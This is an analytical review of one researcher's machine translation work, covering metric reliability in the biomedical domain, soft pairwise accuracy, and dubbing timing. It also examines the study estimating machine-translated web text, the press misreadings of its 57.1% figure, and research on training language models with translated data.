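Researchers train metrics like COMET on human ratings collected at WMT and usually test them there too, often on the same kinds of text. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), with Thompson as last author, asked how much of the metrics' success comes from this match. They took 21 WMT participants' translations of biomedical abstracts, in 11 language directions, and commissioned new professional references. Linguists with medical experience marked the errors,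 giving about 25,000 judgments.

Correlations from two test sets are hard to compare because they also depend on how good the translations are. The researchers therefore used three simple word- and character-matching metrics, including BLEU, as a baseline. These metrics' average correlation with the human judgments was 0.142 on WMT text and 0.168 on biomedical text. The last two columns show how far each metric was above or below this baseline.

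| Metric | WMT | Biomedical | Lead on WMT | Lead on biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET 2021, trained on overall ratings | 0.309 | 0.284 | +0.167 | +0.116 |
| COMET 2021, also trained on marked errors | 0.328 | 0.249 | +0.186 | +0.081 |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | +0.074 | +0.059 |
| Prism | 0.216 | 0.242 | +0.074 | +0.074 |
| Prism-src | 0.121 | 0.267 | −0.021 | +0.099 |

COMET lost between a third and more than half of its lead, while Prism, which isn't trained on human ratings, kept all of its own. The first COMET in the table was still the best metric on biomedical text, so the finding is a reason to distrust the size of COMET's lead, but not a reason to go back to BLEU. More varied ratings would help. In a separate experiment, adding 1,000 biomedical judgments to COMET's training raised its correlation from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328.

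The design's weak point is its baseline, because Zouhar and colleagues assume that simple metrics work equally well on any subject. From WMT to biomedical text, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213, while the correlation for TER, another of the three simple metrics, fell from 0.140 to 0.100. The study also covers only one unfamiliar subject. Still, the choice of baseline does not easily explain why the raw correlations fell for every metric trained on ratings and rose for Prism and BERTScore.

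### Soft pairwise accuracy

All these studies need some way of deciding which metric agrees best with people. From 2021 to 2023 WMT used pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems for which the metric and the human judges prefer the same system. This treats a near tie like a clear win. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed comparing how confident the two are:

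SPA = average over all pairs of systems (i, j) of 1 − |pʰᵢⱼ − pᵐᵢⱼ|

SPA stands for soft pairwise accuracy. The value pʰ comes from the human scores and pᵐ from the metric's. To calculate p, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores for each sentence and recalculates the difference between their averages. It does this 1,000 times. The value of p is the share of these shuffles in which system i's lead is at least as large as its real one. A p near 0 means that i is clearly better, a p near 1 means that j is, and a p of 0.5 means that the scores favour neither system.

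Suppose the human scores for two systems give a p of 0.45, almost a tie with system i slightly ahead. Metric A gives 0.01 and metric B gives 0.55. Under pairwise accuracy, A gets 1 because it ranks the same system higher as the human scores do, and B gets 0. Under SPA, A gets 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 and B gets 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. That seems fairer, since A shows a big difference where the judges saw hardly any.

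Pairwise accuracy also produces many ties. On the 2022 English–German data, with 14 systems, it gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, while SPA gave each metric a different score. Across six data sets, the researchers found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics with SPA, and its rankings changed less when they removed some of the systems. These results don't prove that SPA's rankings are more correct, because nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics.

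WMT made SPA its official measure for ranking metrics on whole systems in 2024. Thompson, Mathur and their co-author Daniel Deutsch also co-wrote the findings of that year's metrics task, so this wasn't entirely an outside endorsement. But others have also used SPA. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) describes both SPA and pairwise accuracy as having gained prominence, and uses both in its analysis. Thompson did the SPA work independently of his job at Amazon.

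### How people dub television

Thompson's research on dubbing was closer to Amazon's own business. Federico's group had earlier tried to make automatic dubs match the timing of the video by keeping each translation within 10% of the original's length in characters, assuming that texts of similar length take a similar time to speak. In *Dubbing in Practice* (2022), Brannon, Virkar and Thompson checked whether professional dubbers do anything like this. Virkar had also worked on the earlier systems.

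They collected 319.57 hours of video from 54 Amazon Studios titles, all originally in English. Most of the comparisons use only 35.68 hours, from 11 shows with both German and Spanish dubs. They used Vecalign to match the English lines to the dubbed ones, giving 42,850 pairs. For fewer than a tenth of these pairs, the German dubbing scripts included whether the speaker's mouth was visible.

To measure timing, the researchers divided the time when both actors are speaking by the time when at least one is. If the original line runs from 0 to 2 seconds and the dub from 0.5 to 2.5, the overlap is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. The measured average was 0.658. It was only slightly higher when the mouth was visible (0.684) than when it wasn't (0.662). However, the scripts may label visibility mainly in scenes that mix the two, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

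Dubbers paid even less attention to length in characters. Among visible lines of at least 50 characters, nearly 60% of the dubs differed in length from the original by more than 10%. Similarity in length correlated only weakly with good timing (0.279). The dubbing actors varied their speaking rate less than the original cast did, and the researchers concluded that dubbers would rather miss the timing than speak at an unnatural speed.

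Lip-sync was weaker still. When the mouth was visible, the original and dubbed sounds required the same mouth shape only about 12.4% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because small errors in locating the sounds would lower the measured one. The match rate was above chance, and more so when the mouth was visible, which suggests that dubbers match lips when they easily can.

They didn't seem to sacrifice accuracy for any of this, since COMET-QE and Prism-src gave visible and hidden lines nearly the same scores. This finding is less certain than the timing results, because Zouhar and colleagues later showed that metrics like COMET can be unreliable on unfamiliar text, and television dialogue is very different from news. Brannon and colleagues wanted human raters to check it.

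The dubs also carried over some of the original delivery. When an English actor said a word louder or at a higher pitch than the rest of the line, the dubbing actor tended to do the same with the matching word. The correlations were weak, around 0.1, compared with about zero for unrelated words in the same line. A system that turns speech into text, translates it and reads out the result loses this emphasis.

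Brannon and colleagues concluded that automatic dubbing should put natural speech and good translation first, and should work on timing directly instead of on the number of characters. The evidence covers what professionals do in two European languages, not what viewers prefer, and a synthetic voice may have different limits from an actor's. Thompson and Federico turned to timing in two 2023 papers written with others and listed on the CSAuthors page *Brian Thompson*, *Jointly Optimizing Translations and Speech Timing to Improve Isochrony in Automatic Dubbing* and *Improving Isochronous Machine Translation with Target Factors and Auxiliary Counters*. Researchers use "isochrony" to mean speech that starts and stops when the original does.

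## The 2024 study of machine-translated text on the web

The web study began after several of Thompson's colleagues, who worked in machine translation and were native speakers of low-resource languages, noticed that much of the web in those languages looked machine-made. Mehak Dhaliwal, then an Amazon intern and now a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gave this account in VICE's *A ‘Shocking’ Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine*.

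In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues set out to measure how widespread machine-translated text was on the web. They posted a first version in January 2024 and published the final one that August in the Findings volume of ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics.

Thompson and his colleagues counted how many languages a text appeared in, rather than trying to recognise machine translation sentence by sentence. Text that exists in many languages is more likely to be machine output, because a program can translate a page into dozens of languages for almost nothing, while a human translator has to be paid for each one.

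### Building the corpus

The study used ccMatrix, which Schwenk and colleagues had built from Common Crawl with LASER. ccMatrix has 10.9 billion sentence pairs, each in two languages. To find sentences that exist in more than two languages, Thompson and his co-authors merged pairs that share a sentence. If ccMatrix pairs the English "hello" with the Spanish "hola" and also with the Portuguese "olá", all three go into one group. The number of languages in a group is its parallelism, here 3, and a group with at least three languages is multi-way parallel.

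The program started with the pairs that had the highest margin scores, the ones LASER matched most clearly. If neither sentence was in the corpus yet, the pair became a new group. If one was, the other joined its group. If both were, the program ignored the pair. For example, ccMatrix might contain a low-scoring bad match between "hello" and "adiós". By the time the program reached it, "adiós" would probably already be in a group with "goodbye", so the mistake would do no harm.

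The program then kept only one sentence per language in each group, because the extra ones mostly differed in punctuation or capital letters. Removing all repetition reduced 21.7 billion sentences to 6.4 billion, in 2.2 billion groups and 90 languages. The result was the largest multi-way parallel corpus anyone had made.

The study used ccMatrix because it was the largest corpus available and came with margin scores. The researchers also expected it to represent the web better than ParaCrawl, which deliberately looks for sites with many translations and so was poorly suited to measuring how much of the web is translated. Thompson had spent much of his doctorate on tools for matching pages and aligning their sentences, but he used none of them in this study.

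### Findings

In the Common Crawl data behind ccMatrix, 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones had at least one translation. These figures include both originals and their translations.

Average parallelism was 4.0 in the ten languages with the most data and 8.6 in the ten with the least. Some of that gap would probably exist without machine translation. Few people translate a text only into Xhosa, so a text available in Xhosa is usually available in several larger languages too.

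The researchers then compared groups of different sizes. The quality scores in the table come from CometQE, a program that estimates translation quality, and are averages over eight translation directions, with a million sentence pairs for each. The last column is the share of English sentences that professional linguists classified as "conversation and opinion", one of 20 topics.

| Languages in group | Groups (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Share of sentences | Quality score | Conversation and opinion |
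|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

Quality fell in all eight directions, by between 3.3 points (Japanese to English) and 8.8 points (Chinese to English).

To understand the change in topics, the researchers took 100 highly parallel sentences from the "conversation and opinion" group and searched the web for them. Most came from articles that took little expertise or effort to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. The English showed no signs of translation. The researchers concluded that people were producing such articles in English, probably for advertising revenue, then machine-translating them to earn more from other languages.

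This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a small sample from one topic in one language, and the researchers wrote that it needed more investigation. The topic is also something of a catch-all. In their instructions to the linguists, the researchers classified a line of fiction about a warrior as "conversation and opinion", along with a forum user telling someone to go away. The linguists probably often put short sentences without context in this category, and highly parallel sentences tend to be shorter, so length may explain some of the rise from 22.5% to 40.1%.

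### How strong is the case for machine translation?

The study's argument starts from the finding that translations get worse as the number of languages a sentence is translated into rises, which suggests that more of them come from machines. In low-resource languages, most translated sentences belong to multi-way parallel groups, so most are probably machine output. Since a large share of all sentences in these languages have a translation, a large share of the web text in these languages must be machine-translated.

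The evidence for machine translation is indirect. The highly parallel sentences are also shorter and on different topics, which could have lowered their quality scores, since Zouhar and colleagues found that metrics trained on human ratings become less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. The merging may also have lowered the scores, because two sentences that each match a third can end up in the same group even if they are poor translations of each other. This can happen more often in large groups. Still, a steady fall in all eight directions is hard to explain without a good deal of machine translation.

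The evidence for low-resource languages is weaker, and the claim about the smallest ones is partly an extrapolation. The researchers measured quality only in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, because CometQE had been trained on ratings in the language pairs they tested. They could calculate the share of sentences with a translation for only 54 of the 90 languages, because including the 36 smallest would have required processing the Common Crawl data again, which was too expensive.

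Some highly parallel text in these languages is certainly human work. In The Atlantic article *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages*, Wong (2024) notes that Bible translations and missionary websites were for years the main sources of text in many low-resource African languages. Such texts exist in a great many languages, so they would raise average parallelism even without machine translation. In the English sample, religious sentences made up 3.4% of two-language groups and 5.4% of the largest groups. The share may be much higher in a language with little other text.

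LASER also introduces bias because it tends to score machine translations higher than human ones. Machine output may therefore be more likely to enter ccMatrix, which would make the problem look bigger than it is. But the method also misses machine translations if the original has disappeared from the web or if LASER represents the language badly, so the true share of machine-translated text could be higher or lower than the corpus suggests.

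The data are also old, coming from web pages that Common Crawl collected between 2017 and 2020. They consist of separate sentences, so they can't show what share of whole pages is machine-translated. The study gives good evidence that text that appears in many languages is more often machine-translated, which supports what the native speakers had noticed. It doesn't give a reliable figure for how much of the web in any language is machine-translated.

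### What 57.1% means

The best-known number from the study is 57.1%. It is the share of sentences in the corpus that belong to groups of three or more languages, and it follows from the table:

(1,895 + 1,004 + 745) / 6,379 = 3,644 / 6,379 = 57.1%

The denominator of the 57.1% figure includes only sentences that have a translation, because the corpus excludes those without one. Of 1,000 typical English sentences from the web, about 906 have no known translation, so the calculation ignores them. If 57.1% of the other 94 were multi-way parallel, that would be about 54 sentences, or 5% of the total. The real English figure may differ, but it can't be higher than 9.4%.

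The figure also isn't the share of the corpus that machines produced, because the 3,644 million sentences include originals as well as translations. The sentences fall into 820 million groups, so if each group contains one original, 2,824 million are translations. Even if machines produced all of these translations, they would make up 44% of the corpus.

The newest pages in the data date from 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the number also doesn't reflect text written by chatbots.

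### How the press reported it

VICE covered the first version within days and reported that over half of the sentences on the web had been translated into two or more languages. It noted that the 57.1% referred to sentences in the corpus, but took this to mean that most of the internet is translated.

Later articles added generative AI to the study's findings. Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* said the study had found that 57% of online content was either AI-generated or translated by AI. It also discussed model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on the output of other models, and said the linguists had demonstrated this by sorting sentences by topic, but Thompson and his co-authors hadn't trained any models. In September 2024, Business Insider India's *The internet has more AI-generated content today than human-created* left out translation and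 reported, citing Forbes, that AI generates 57% of internet content.

After Windows Central used the number in *Sam Altman indicated it's impossible to create ChatGPT without copyrighted material*, two readers objected in the site's forum that the study was about machine translation, which is much older than ChatGPT. One of them asked the site to remove the study from the article.

The trade press was more accurate. In *Amazon Research on Machine Translated Web Content Data Quality LLM Training*, Slator left out the 57.1% figure and described the corpus correctly. But it reported that machine-generated text makes up a large fraction of total web content, which the researchers had claimed only for lower-resource languages.

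The paper's title probably contributed to these mistakes. It refers to "a shocking amount of the web", but the study has no overall figure for how much of the web is machine-translated, and a journalist looking for one could easily have settled on 57.1%.

Newer studies do estimate how much of the web AI has written. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on nearly half a million English pages from Common Crawl. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing, and the share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false positives seem too rare to explain the rise.

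The 52% figure comes from the marketing firm Graphite. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), Graphite analysed 65,000 English articles published between January 2020 and May 2025 and counted an article as AI-generated if AI had produced more than half of it. The figure is close to 57.1% only by coincidence, since it concerns whether people or AI wrote recent English articles, while the 57.1% concerns how many languages translated sentences appear in.

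Thompson has said little about the study in public. Politico's technology newsletter reported that he said by email he couldn't comment, but pointed to the paper's suggestion that companies filter machine-translated text out of their training data. The quotes in VICE and The Atlantic came from Dhaliwal. Thompson doesn't seem to have given interviews or written posts about AI risk or policy.

### Would filtering work?

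The paper has two suggestions for filtering. The first is to run machine translation detectors on ordinary text in low-resource languages as well as on parallel text, where researchers had usually proposed using them. The second is to treat a sentence's presence in many languages as a warning sign.

Recent tests of the first idea are discouraging. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested whether detectors could tell if a person or a machine had translated a single sentence, without seeing the source text. They tried three large language models from 2025, including GPT-5. On one set of Swahili sentences, GPT-5 recognised 75% of the human translations but only 14% of the machine ones. At those rates, using it to filter machine translations out of a corpus of 500 human and 500 machine sentences would remove 125 of the human ones and 70 of the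 machine ones, raising the share of machine text from 50% to 53%.

Smaller models that the researchers trained for the task did much better, but mainly on legislative text and on output from translation systems represented in their training data. They missed far more machine translations when the text came from other systems or was medical or conversational. Giving them passages of up to 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of single sentences helped a lot.

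Bad translations were also easier to detect. That is somewhat reassuring for Thompson's proposal, because much of the machine translation on the web comes from older systems and is probably poor by current standards. A filter may catch the worst translations and miss fluent ones, which presumably do less damage.

Counting languages works equally well on fluent translations, but it would also throw out Bibles, laws and other texts that people have carefully translated into many languages. In a language with little text, these could be a large part of the good material. Combining the count with a quality score would make more sense.

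### Training on translated text

Thompson and his co-authors warned that machine-translated data could make language models less fluent and more likely to hallucinate, or make things up. They worried both that machine translation introduces errors and that the texts people choose to translate in bulk are poor to begin with. Researchers have since deliberately trained models on machine-translated text, which tests the concern about translation errors.

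Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small English models on text machine-translated from 24 languages and compared them with models trained on the same amount of original English. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A perplexity of 15 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 15 equally likely tokens. With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on original English scored 15.3 on English web pages, and the best of the others, trained on translations from Swedish, scored 21.0. This comparison favours the model trained on original English, because its training text came from the same collection as the test pages. But no model trained on translations matched it on Kunz's other perplexity tests.

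The difference in grammar was smaller. The model trained on original English picked the correct sentence over an incorrect one 75.4% of the time, and the Swedish-based model did so 74.4% of the time.

Kunz compared equal amounts of text, but a company building a Welsh or Swahili model can't find enough original text to have that choice. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, tested how well translated text works in that situation. They machine-translated about 100 billion tokens of educational English web text into nine languages, one sentence at a time, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the translations and the English source.

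Across the nine languages, the model averaged 43.8% on tests of understanding and reasoning. Google's Gemma, with twice as many parameters, got the same score, while Llama 3.2 got 40.4%. The new model scored highest in Swahili and Welsh. But it scored lowest of all the models compared on French grammar and vocabulary (65.1% on average) and on questions about everyday life in Indonesia, written by native speakers (48.8%).

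Wang and colleagues then continued the training with a mixture that was about half ordinary web text in the ten languages. This added some 45 billion tokens of web text, less than 3% of the total. The French score rose to 74.8% and the Indonesian score to 57.6%. Some of the improvement may come from more training or more varied topics, but a modest amount of original text seems to repair much of the damage.

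Other experiments had similar results. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reports that models for Indonesian and Tamil often did better when trained on translated text and then original text than when trained on original text alone, even when they used less original text. Tasks that depend on culture, such as recognising toxic language, needed more original text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a corpus of 4.8 trillion machine-translated tokens in 36 languages. In Norwegian, models trained on original text did better on idioms and local knowledge, while those trained on translations could do better on adapted versions of English tests. The reasoning scores in Wang and colleagues' experiment should therefore be read with caution, since several of their tests were also originally in English. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) also reports encouraging early results from translated data, but recommends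 larger studies that look closely at language quality.

The weak French and Indonesian scores fit the warning about fluency. The results also show that machine translation can be very useful when the English source is good, so the choice of texts may matter more than the translation errors. Wang and colleagues started with educational pages, while the web's machine-translated text seems to include a lot of lower-quality material, such as advice for new boat owners. None of these experiments tested the warning directly, which would require comparing a model trained on ordinary web text in a low-resource language with one trained on the same text without its multi-way parallel sentences.
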